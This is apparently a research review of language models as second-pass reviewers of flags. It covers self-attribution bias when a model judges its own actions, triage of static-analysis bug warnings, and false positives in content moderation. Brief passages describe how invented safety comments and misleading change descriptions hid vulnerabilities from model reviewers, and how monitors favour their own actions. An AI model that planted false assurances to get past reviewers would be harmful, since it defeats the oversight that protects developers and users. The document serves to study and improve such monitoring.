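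These models are old, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven models gave their own selections a higher average score, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points. But some models' selections scored well with almost every judge. After the researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's severity, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the difference between scores for a model's own selections and for others' was only 0.003 points. This result may not apply to code or prose, because a list of story elements may give a model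 too little to recognise.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, found that every judge in its comparison of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked that same answer. This held even for a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Because the rankings are of the same answer, the difference can't be explained by the judge's answer being better. It could still come from the model's medical opinions, since a model that favours a certain treatment will recommend it when writing and reward it when judging.

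A service can test whether its reviewer favours its own actions by using the comparison from Roytburg and colleagues. It would collect correctly flagged actions by the reviewer's own model and equally harmful, correctly flagged actions by another model, then compare the share of flags the reviewer clears in each set. If the reviewer clears 20% of the flags in both sets, it is bad at judging commands but is not favouring its own.

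### Telling the model whose work it is

Telling a model who wrote something affects its ratings much less than placing the text in the model's own turn, at least for code. Khullar and colleagues kept the neutral layout and told models that an insecure patch was their own, told them it was another model's, or said nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

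In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues found that telling a judge whose selection it was scoring changed the score. They took selections that the judge had scored almost equally and labelled them "your own selection" or "another language model", regardless of who had made them. Selections with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than those with the other label, and all ten models favoured the "own" label. Compared with their earlier blind scores, six models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the "another model" label, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised theirs for the "own" label. When the researchers repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered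 feasibility scores.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the effect is about 0.7 points for story elements and about 0.2 for research proposals. Khullar and colleagues treat half a point as negligible, which falls between the two. A story's originality is also largely a matter of taste, so a label can influence its score more easily than the score of an insecure patch. Judging flags on borderline messages may be closer to the story task.

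### When only the flag is the model's own

If the flagged item is the model's own action, self-attribution bias makes the model more likely to clear the flag. In the nurse's case, however, the model produced only the verdict, and none of the experiments described so far tests whether a model would also defend its own verdict.

The closest test is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). Google's Gemma 3 12B answered two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. A second prompt then asked for a final answer, either with no advice or with advice from a fictional model whose accuracy was stated. This prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

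Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed it. On a trivial task (saying which of two numbers was even), it usually abandoned a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it wasn't merely copying the earlier answer.

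The effect of seeing the first answer depended on whose answer Gemma was told it was. When the researchers said it came from another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not significant.

Seeing its own answer also made Gemma overconfident. With no advice and the answer hidden, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. When the answer was visible, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, although the answer gave it no new information. Suppose the nurse's flag has a 5% chance of being correct, and flags below about 9% should be cleared. A reviewer that raised its estimate to 26% because the flag was its own would wrongly uphold it.

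Hiding the first answer did not always improve Gemma's judgement. When Gemma could not see its answer, contradictory advice left its confidence 30 points too low. When it could, its bias towards that answer offset its overreaction to the advice, and its confidence was only 9 points too high. A review prompt that hides the model's earlier verdict but suggests that the flag was a mistake might therefore lead the model to clear too many correct flags.

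In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models positions on moral dilemmas, which have no agreed solution. The models had not chosen these positions, but each was described as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. Models were more influenced by positions presented as their own. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models and also reports that their evaluations may lean towards their initial choices. The tendency isn't universal. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested whether models keep putting money into a failing investment, and found them fairly rational when deciding alone but prone to persisting when the scenario added social pressure or a threat to their identity.

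No published study appears to have run the corresponding test on flags. Such a test would show a model the same message with a flag as the model's own earlier turn, with the same flag attributed to another model, and with no flag. It would count separately how often the model upheld false flags and how often it cleared correct ones. Gemma's results do not settle what this test would find, even for flags attributed to another model. Gemma was not less likely to change its answer when shown a first answer attributed to another model, but in the anchoring experiments, most models shifted towards scores and labels that had not been described as their own.

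### Fresh conversations and different models

The best-supported remedy for self-attribution bias is to move the action into a new conversation and present it as something a user has submitted. On the software problems, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99. Khullar and colleagues always made the two changes together, so it isn't clear whether either would be enough alone, and a service should make both. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse the processing the model has already done on the conversation.

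The new conversation still has to contain the facts the reviewer needs. Without the user's request to "clean up old branches", the reviewer can't tell whether the deletion was authorised. It doesn't need the agent's reasons for the deletion, which Claude Code also withholds from its classifier.

On the software problems, using a different model worked as well as starting a new conversation. Models that rated another model's patches reached 0.99 even in the layout that caused the bias. A different model therefore has no advantage over a new conversation on this measure, but it could still catch mistakes that the first model would repeat, as a review by GPT-5.4 did in Song's experiment.

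The choice of model matters, because closely related models may share biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family, and one in which they favoured models that behave like them. Different models can also make the same mistakes without any favouritism, as the graders in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did.

Hiding the author's name does much less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, it removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers. Falsely telling the reviewer that another model did the work could make it too harsh. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, eight of the ten judges gave scores 0.2 to 0.5 points lower with that label than when blind. A reviewer that is too harsh on an action will uphold false flags. Leaving the author unstated avoids both errors.

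## Tests on software bug warnings whose truth is known

Warnings from bug-finding tools are a more direct test of flag review than trivia answers or essays. They are real flags, and most are false positives. Whether a warning is correct depends on what the program does rather than on how someone reads a policy. An expert can often settle the question by tracing the code, and a later security fix may confirm the answer, but neither check is possible for the nurse's message.

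Most of these warnings come from *static analysis* tools, which examine a program's source code without running it and report places where the program could fail or let an attacker in. To avoid missing bugs, these tools assume the program could take almost any route through its code, so they also report failures that can never happen.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied the advertising software of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, where more than 90% of the bug-detection tool's warnings were false. According to interviews with five employees, a developer spent about 10 minutes on each warning, and a second person spent another 10 on any warning the first had dismissed. Tencent's staff were already doing by hand what a review call does.

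### From warning to verdict

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) gives an example from a standard set of test programs. A web program puts a value sent by a visitor into a list between the words "safe" and "moresafe". It then deletes the first item and uses the second remaining item, which is always "moresafe", in a database query. CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, detects only that the visitor's value enters the list and that something from the list enters the query. It warns of SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor slips commands into a database query, although the visitor's value never reaches the query.

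The ZeroFalse system sends such a warning to a language model with this evidence:

- the relevant code, including the functions that the data passes through
- the path of the data, step by step, from the visitor's request to the query
- the type of flaw, with 10 to 20 rules describing risky code, safe code, and operations that people often mistake for protection

The model classifies the warning as real or false and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. To dismiss this warning for the right reason, it has to work out what the list contains after the deletion, which CodeQL did not do.

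The extra evidence made a large difference to some models. Iranmanesh and colleagues scored them by F1, a figure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of false warnings a model clears with the share of its clearances that are right. On warnings from real projects, GPT-5 scored 0.62 when it saw only the warning's text and a few lines of code around each step, and 0.955 when it saw the full evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.37 with the full evidence because it then rarely cleared a warning.

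### High scores, and the bugs behind them

The real-project test contained 58 warnings from seven open-source Java projects, 35 of them false and 23 real. The reported rates imply that GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the 35 false warnings and none of the real ones. A small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, dismissed 33 false warnings but also 5 of the 23 real ones. Its F1 score, 0.904, was only slightly lower than GPT-5's despite those 5 missed flaws.

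The set is too small to show that GPT-5 is safe. A reviewer that clears 12% of real flaws would have about a 5% chance of clearing none of 23. The warnings are also less varied than you might expect from their number, since 29 of the 35 false ones came from two projects that contributed no real flaws. Iranmanesh and colleagues labelled each warning by comparing it with the fix for a known vulnerability, so a warning about a flaw nobody had fixed yet would count as false.

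The Tencent study is larger, with 328 false warnings and 105 real bugs. Its most accurate method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would follow the path in the warning, and a language model then judges whether those conditions can all hold. With four models, it dismissed 94 to 98% of the false warnings, but also 12 to 25% of the real bugs (roughly 13 to 26 of the 105). Du and colleagues call this high recall (the share of real bugs kept), but note that companies expect at least 90%, so people still have to check some of the results.

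"Recall" is easy to misread in this literature. In the ZeroFalse results, it is the share of *false* warnings that the model correctly identifies as false, so high recall does not show that the model recognizes real flaws.

Accuracy can be just as misleading. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 were both 93% accurate with LLM4PFA, but GPT-4o wrongly dismissed about 26 real bugs as false positives and Claude about 13. LineVul, an older kind of classifier, was 76% accurate even though it labelled every warning a false positive. The best of the 16 combinations of model and prompt that Du and colleagues tried without static analysis reached only 72%.

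The results with plain prompts suggest that just asking a model whether a warning is false may help little. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o cleared 45% of the false warnings and 34% of the real bugs, so it was only slightly more likely to clear a false warning than a real bug. The improvement with LLM4PFA fits the earlier evidence that a review works better when it brings in new information.

### One failing run against every possible run

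Clearing a bug warning requires more proof than upholding it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that a single failing run is enough to confirm a bug, whereas clearing the warning asserts that no run can fail. A developer can test a claimed bug by running the program on the suspect input, but one successful run can't show that a warning is false. Kadavath and colleagues hoped that checking an answer would often be easier than finding one, and for bug warnings this holds mainly when the answer is "real bug".

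One example comes from an Android audio driver (software that operates a phone's sound hardware). The driver reads a number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and otherwise uses it as the limit for writing into a 16-slot array. A static-analysis tool warned that the driver could write past the end of the array. The warning looks false because the check comes just before the write, and both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers missed the bug.

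But a negative number also passes the check. The driver then copies it from a 64-bit variable into a 32-bit one, which discards half of its bits and can make it positive. For example, −4,294,967,279 becomes 17, and the driver writes outside the array. The explanation that the check limits the number to 16 is convincing, but it leaves out negative numbers, which are half of the possible inputs.

Li and colleagues therefore built EVIDENT, in which the model writes a small program, called a *harness*, but doesn't decide whether to clear the warning. The harness sets up what the driver needs and calls the suspect code. Frama-C, an established static-analysis tool, then works out every value that could reach the suspect operation. Analysing the whole Android kernel (the core of the operating system) this precisely would be impractical, but a harness is small enough.

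The model could still make the audio-driver mistake by writing a harness that only allows inputs from 0 to 16. Frama-C would then correctly find no failure in the harness, although the real driver has one. EVIDENT guards against this by making numeric inputs cover every value their type allows, and by checking that the harness doesn't narrow them afterwards. It also checks that the analysis reaches the suspect operation without skipping steps on the reported path. If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness. EVIDENT clears the warning only if the harness passes every check and Frama-C rules out the failure.

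### How accuracy rose while more bugs disappeared

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. They compared it with two systems in which the model makes the decision. BugLens guides a model through structured reasoning about a warning and lets it look up code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could search the full kernel source and reason at length. One version of Codex also had instructions to prioritize avoiding missed bugs and to keep a warning when unsure.

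All the results below are for GPT-5.5. The last column adds up the mistakes, counting clearing a warning about a real bug as ten times as bad as keeping a false warning, the same ratio as in the nurse's case.

| Reviewer | False warnings cleared, of 160 | Real bugs cleared, of 40 | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (keep every warning) | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 160 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% | 216 |
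| Codex, cautious | 123 | 11 | 76.0% | 147 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% | 173 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% | 58 |

Letting the model decide raised accuracy by 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points over EVIDENT, but the model cleared 27.5 to 45% of the real bugs. BugLens cleared 25 more false warnings than EVIDENT and lost 14 real bugs, so it made 11 more correct decisions out of 200, which is 5.5 points. Accuracy gives a saved inspection and a hidden bug equal weight, but BugLens is better than EVIDENT only if a hidden bug is less than 1.8 times as bad as a wasted inspection. If it is ten times as bad, both BugLens and the standard Codex are worse than no reviewer.

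Accuracy is even more misleading when real bugs are rarer. If 5% of warnings were real instead of 20%, and each system still cleared the same share of false warnings and of real bugs, BugLens would be about 79% accurate and EVIDENT about 66%. BugLens's lead would grow from 5.5 points to 13, even though it would still clear 35% of the real bugs.

The cautious instructions worked surprisingly well. Codex cleared 11 real bugs instead of 18, and only one fewer false warning. In most of the earlier experiments, a change of wording raised or lowered both counts together. Here the wording seems to have mattered most on warnings where Codex had some doubt, but a difference of seven bugs is too small to generalize from. Codex also still cleared 11 of the 40 real bugs, which is a lot.

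To test whether the model lacked the right evidence or misjudged the evidence it had, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the finished harnesses and Frama-C's results and let it make the final decision. It cleared 98 false warnings, four fewer than EVIDENT, but it also wrongly cleared four real bugs. In three of those cases, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers. In the other, it overrode Frama-C's alarm because the operation looked safe. When the researchers instead let the model choose the harness's input values and left out the checks, the system cleared 116 false warnings and nine real bugs. It missed eight of those bugs because the model had made the range of inputs too narrow.

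EVIDENT lost none of the 40 real bugs, but this result calls for some caution. A system that loses 7% of real bugs would still have about a 5% chance of losing none in a sample of 40. The same detection tool found 39 of the bugs. The researchers developed the harness checks on these 200 warnings, although with a different model from those in the final test. The checks don't prove that a harness is faithful to the driver, so an unfamiliar kind of mistake could still hide a bug.

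In exchange for this safety, EVIDENT left 58 of the 160 false warnings for people to inspect and took about 10 minutes of computing per warning, though a company can process many at once. The false warnings often remained because Frama-C was too imprecise or because the analysis used simplified versions of the functions that the driver calls.

### When the review gives no answer

EVIDENT keeps the warning when the model can't produce a valid harness or the analysis runs out of time, which is called "failing closed" in deployed systems.

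GPT-5.5 left one warning unresolved, while the three weaker models left 84 between them, of which 78 were false and six were real bugs. Dismissing warnings that a model failed to resolve would have made the weaker models look more useful, but it would have hidden all six bugs. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave no usable result on 47 of the 200 warnings, so keeping unresolved warnings is most burdensome with that model.

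A warning that the model leaves undecided may be more likely to be real. The systems in which the model decides left only seven warnings undecided across all their tests. All seven were real bugs, although only one in five of all warnings was real. Some of the seven may be the same bug in different tests, so the evidence is weak. It still suggests that a model leaving a warning undecided is different from a technical failure, and a service should log the two separately even if it keeps the flag in both cases.

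### Alarms get checked more than assurances

Besides the flag, a review prompt can contain reassurances, such as a static-analysis report or a programmer's comment saying that the program checks a value before using it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models examine these reassurances as carefully as they examine alarms.

In one study, eleven model configurations from four companies judged whether functions from open-source C and C++ programs were vulnerable. The functions came in 916 pairs, each with a function containing a known vulnerability and the same function after the fix. The models made 16,572 judgements in total. The notes accompanying the code changed, but the code stayed the same.

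Some notes were true, and others contained a false statement that a careful reader could disprove from the function itself. Vulnerable functions got a *false assurance* that the missing check was present. One such note said that line 12 made sure a number wasn't negative, but that line only returned an error code. Fixed functions got a *false alarm* that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations, so that any difference would come from the falsehood rather than from the presence of notes.

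False assurances misled many of the models. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Liu and Gao later tested the finding on seven more models, and four of them found significantly fewer vulnerabilities with false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it for some. For example, deepseek-chat correctly judged 67% of the fixed functions to be safe when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. Its written answers suggest that false alarms helped by leading it to inspect the code. When told that a check was missing, it usually went to that line, found the check and rejected the note, but when told that a check was present, it often repeated the claim and moved on. It disputed 80% of the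 false alarms and 28% of the false assurances.

By contrast, when Shahriar and colleagues labelled code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", the labels affected correct and false alarms by similar amounts. Unlike a bare label, a claim about a particular line gives the model something specific to check, and the model seems more likely to check it when the claim is alarming. One exception was qwen-plus, which disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms.

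The finding is good news for reviewing false positives, because a model that looks for the supposedly missing check will often find it. But it also suggests how a model could miss the audio-driver bug. If the model stops at the first thing that looks like a check, it will clear real bugs in which the check exists but doesn't work.

Another of Liu and Gao's results supports this worry. When asked directly to check individual claims against the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also wrongly refuted 45% of the true alarms, compared with 2% of the true assurances. A reviewer that did the same would dismiss a large share of correct flags. The result comes from one model, though, and an alarm that is true of one function doesn't always amount to a vulnerability in the whole program.

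Attackers can also exploit a model's trust in assurances. Liu and Gao cite an attack that hides flaws from models by adding comments with invented safety claims, including fake tool reports. In another study they cite, misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems. They also mention a 100-sample test in which hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the risk probably depends on the attack and the model.

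### Checking each claim separately

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to distrust the notes. Liu and Gao tried rewriting each assurance as a claim for the model to verify. On the first set of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerabilities under false assurances from 64% to 82%. When they repeated the test on new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. In the first test, they had picked the best of four prompts using the same examples they scored it on. A service that tunes its review prompt on a small set of labelled flags can make the same mistake.

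Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. This call receives the function and the list of claims, marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it. The main call then receives the notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. Liu and Gao fixed this method in advance and tested it once on 300 new pairs. When the notes gave false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, a statistically significant gain. Its accuracy with true notes didn't change.

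For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%. With true notes, its detection fell by about 5 points. Neither change was significant. The method may therefore help some models and do little for others.

In an earlier comparison, deepseek-chat gained 13 points when the researchers showed it which claims the code contradicted, but only 6 when they deleted those claims. The model apparently benefits from an explicit correction, perhaps because it would otherwise make the same false assumptions itself.

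For flag review, the method is better suited to checking the supporting evidence than the flag itself. The main call can still find the vulnerability in the code if the checking call wrongly refutes one of several notes, but when the flag is a single alarm, a wrong refutation dismisses a real vulnerability. A service could send each reassuring statement to a separate check and clear the alarm only if more than one model refutes it.

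A second look can also push a model towards raising alarms. In a pilot with 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs without the tool's notes and in 11 with them. When Liu and Gao asked it to revisit its verdicts in light of the tool's concerns, it changed seven verdicts, five of them to false alarms on fixed functions, and got 9 pairs right. When it worked through the notes as a checklist, it instead called more functions safe and got only 5 or 6 pairs right. Both prompts asked for more careful work and neither improved the result, though the figures are rough with so few pairs.

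### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to call a success. Du and colleagues emphasise the 94 to 98% of false warnings that their best method cleared, and Li and colleagues emphasise the real bugs that their comparison systems lost. Side by side, both studies found that a model with the final say clears a substantial share of real bugs:

| Reviewer and model | False warnings cleared | Real bugs cleared |
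|---|---|---|
| ZeroFalse, GPT-5 | 91% | 0 of 23 |
| ZeroFalse, gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | about 13 of 105 (12%) |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% | about 26 of 105 (25%) |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 79% | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The remaining gap probably reflects the difficulty of the warnings. GPT-5.5 is much newer than GPT-4o and still lost a larger share of real bugs, so a weaker model can't explain the worse results on kernel drivers. Most of Tencent's warnings involved short pieces of code, and the researchers left out cases the reviewers couldn't settle, which a model is also most likely to get wrong. The functions on which every method failed were on average 96 lines longer than those in the whole set and had 21 more conditional statements. Kernel drivers also depend on code in distant files and on how the manufacturer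 configured the system.

The labels may also overstate some reviewers' accuracy. Tencent's staff, like the models, decided which warnings were false by reading code. If a person and a model both trust a check that doesn't work, the model is credited with correctly dismissing a warning that was in fact real. Two rounds of review make this less likely but can't rule it out, since people had also missed the audio-driver bug.

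The studies also disagree about how much extra evidence helps. It greatly improved GPT-5's results in ZeroFalse, but in Liu and Gao's test, showing deepseek-chat every true note raised its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. ZeroFalse supplied code and data paths from other parts of a project, which the model couldn't otherwise see. Liu and Gao's true notes described a function the model could already see, so they could direct its attention but added few facts.

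These results favour letting program analysis clear the warnings it can settle and sending the rest to people with the model's explanations. Du and colleagues report that such explanations cut the time to inspect a warning from about 10 minutes to 3, and that even partly wrong ones help. They don't report how often a persuasive explanation led someone to dismiss a real bug. A company could measure this by mixing known bugs into the queue and comparing how many its staff dismiss with and without the model's explanations.

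## Flagged posts and prompts: benchmark tests and platform reports

A developer can sometimes settle a disputed bug warning by running the program, but there is no such test for posts and chat messages. Whether the word "queer" is an insult depends on who wrote it, to whom and why, and the text may not include that information. False positives in flagged text have a few recurring causes, and a second call to the same model can correct some of these errors much more easily than others.

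### Alarming words in harmless messages

A programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process is using a violent word for a harmless purpose. A hasty reader might flag the word, but the rest of the sentence shows that the request is harmless, so a slower second reading should catch the mistake. Researchers have built tests around such cases, including XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them.

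Some screening services may now largely avoid this mistake. The commercial service that Tuzhykov tested in October 2026 flagged only 1.3% of harmless English messages, even though most of these messages shared their topic and vocabulary with scams or bullying. Across all languages, it flagged none of 133 warnings and educational texts and none of 126 accounts of past incidents. Ten of its 18 false flags were on near-copies of harmful messages that lacked only the harmful part. If this is typical, reviewers will see many close calls and few obvious mistakes.

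The service also missed 11% of the harmful English messages, and both figures may make it look more accurate than it is. Language models, mostly Claude and Gemini, wrote all the test messages. On a small set written by a third model, the service caught only 19 of 28 harmful messages and flagged 2 of 26 harmless ones. A company hired by the service's vendor paid for the study, though Tuzhykov states that the vendor had no editorial control.

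### Quotation mistaken for endorsement

*Counterspeech* is speech that answers hate or falsehood, often repeating the words it responds to. One example from the research is "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." A filter triggered by the phrase "experimental gene therapy" will remove the correction along with the falsehood.

Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports on a talk by the computer scientist Kristina Gligorić. She said that language models, including the newest commercial ones, confuse counterspeech with the speech it responds to in at least 15 to 20% of cases. The talk appears to draw on an experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, so the claim about newer models must rest on later tests.

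The researchers asked the models whether each text used hateful or false language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked whether the same texts were themselves hate speech or misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 9% and 10% of these replies, respectively. So the 15 to 20% in the talk looks more like a rate of confusion than a rate of false flags. The confusion does seem to contribute to false flags, since GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies on which it had confused mention with use and 5% of the others.

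GPT-4's flags also depended on surface features of the replies. It flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people and 1% of those that defended women. Among replies to misinformation, it flagged a quarter of those with quotation marks and a tenth of those without, even though writers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the quoted words.

GPT-4 had to give these answers as a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then tried longer prompts. One told the model that mentioning hateful or false language doesn't make a text hateful or false, another added worked examples, and a third did both and asked it to think step by step.

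| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies flagged as hate | Hate speech caught | Replies flagged as misinformation | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-letter answer | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| With the instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Both, step by step | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full prompt removed 83% of the false flags for hate speech and 59% of those for misinformation. It isn't clear how much of this came from reasoning, because reasoning was tested only together with the instruction and examples. The instruction or the examples alone removed between 28% and 48% of the false flags. A service could get part of the benefit without a review call by including that guidance in the flagging prompt.

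Gligorić and colleagues ran the full prompt on every text, not just the flagged ones, but their figures put bounds on how many flags a review would clear. Suppose GPT-4 flags posts for hate speech with the one-letter prompt, then reviews its flags with the full prompt without seeing the earlier verdict. The review would clear at least 83% of the false flags, because it can't uphold more of them than the full prompt raises by itself. It would also clear between 3% and 28% of the correct flags, with the share closer to 28% if the two prompts tend to catch different posts.

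Even the lower figure can be too high. The full prompt avoids about 7 false flags per 100 replies and loses about 2.4 correct flags per 100 hateful posts. If clearing a correct flag is ten times as bad as upholding a false one, the change is worth making only where replies of this kind outnumber hateful posts by more than 3 to 1.

Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could also learn to disguise hate as a quotation. And a filter that allows descriptions of harm may miss a call for help. The service Tuzhykov tested didn't flag warnings or old stories, but it caught only 64% of messages in which a bystander reported ongoing harm, compared with 95% of messages from the perpetrators. The main test didn't use the service's special settings for such reports.

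### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

HateCheck, a set of hateful and harmless sentences for testing hate-speech detectors, includes "We fought hard for queer rights", which contains a word that others use as an insult. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that four detectors tested on HateCheck in 2021 correctly judged only about 18 to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues think the detectors had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but little friendly use of slurs.

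Dialect causes a similar error. Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. They learned this from the human labels. When researchers told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

A second reading by the same model seems unlikely to remove an association it learned in training. More time to reason could help if the model knows that some groups have reclaimed a word but overlooked this at first. A note about the writer's dialect helped the annotators and might also help a model, but this needs a separate test because the note could lead the model to excuse real abuse.

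Retraining addresses the cause of false flags. Bernard describes how classifiers at Sony PlayStation flagged positive messages about protected groups because those groups had mostly appeared in abusive training examples. The company used language models to write a more balanced set of examples. According to its engineer, false flags fell without a matching rise in missed abuse.

### Languages the model reads poorly

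Sabadin and colleagues also ran five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages, which native speakers wrote or checked. The harmless sentences, such as counterspeech, looked like hate speech. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table gives some results for the two strongest systems, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard, both language models built to screen text.

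| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | Qwen3Guard: AUROC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: AUROC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 64% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 30% | 12% | 0.80 | 63% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 69% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
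| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 57% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The last column averages individual annotators' success rates on hateful and on harmless sentences, which makes it comparable with an AUROC. Of the 55 combinations of five systems and eleven languages, 51 scored reliably below the annotators.

Both models separate hateful from harmless Hindi barely better than chance, so their low false-flag rate in Hindi does not show that they treat Hindi speakers best. If either model reviewed the flags, it would clear correct and false ones at about the same rate, and changing the threshold would not help.

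A bigger model from the same family may not help either. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average AUROC in nine of the languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but in Arabic the AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. For languages like these, Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to people who speak them.

These models are small, and their developers built them to screen requests to chatbots, so a leading general model might read Arabic much better. The sentences follow templates, unlike real posts. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, the company behind the service that Tuzhykov tested, and Tuteliq sells an approach that the paper favours but doesn't test.

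In Tuzhykov's test, the service caught 93% of harmful messages written in Ukrainian and 89% of those in English, so detection isn't always worse in a less common language. Its false-positive rate was higher in Ukrainian, at 4.3%, but only 0.8% on Ukrainian messages translated from English, so a test made only of translations would have missed the higher rate. All seven false flags on original Ukrainian text were near-copies of harmful messages, so the difference may come from how those messages were written.

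Repeated calls may also disagree more often in such languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less consistently in them. If flags are similarly inconsistent, a second call will clear more of them by chance, including correct ones.

### Facts outside the message

Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". A brother planning a surprise party might write it to a 13-year-old, and so might a stranger grooming the child. Rereading the message can't reveal which of them wrote it, because the words are identical.

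*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) contains similar cases set on Reddit. In one, a request for advice looks ordinary until a moderator reads the user's last seven weeks of comments, which reveal a bankruptcy and show that the request is harmful. In another, a user breaks a spam rule by posting about the same project in several forums, but the project is free software and the promotion is legitimate. Without this context, a moderator can miss a harmful post or flag a legitimate one.

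The review call needs the missing facts, such as the sender's age or the earlier conversation, but extra context will not always improve its decisions. In a further test, Tuzhykov labelled 1,889 of the 2,332 messages with their setting. On the 144 messages labelled as coming from a helpline, the service lost seven correct flags and gained one. The vendor had updated the service between the two tests, but detection rose on the unlabelled messages, so the helpline label probably made the service less likely to flag those messages that carried it. Only one helpline message had been falsely flagged, which is too few to show whether the label can also remove false flags.

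Context also costs privacy. A service that reads seven weeks of comments to decide one flag is examining a lot of ordinary speech.

### A second pass over real flags

No published test appears to have run a second model pass over posts or prompts that a model had already flagged and reported both the false flags removed and the correct flags lost. Several such tests exist for code. For language, the evidence comes from experiments that compare two prompts on the same texts, such as those by Gligorić and colleagues.

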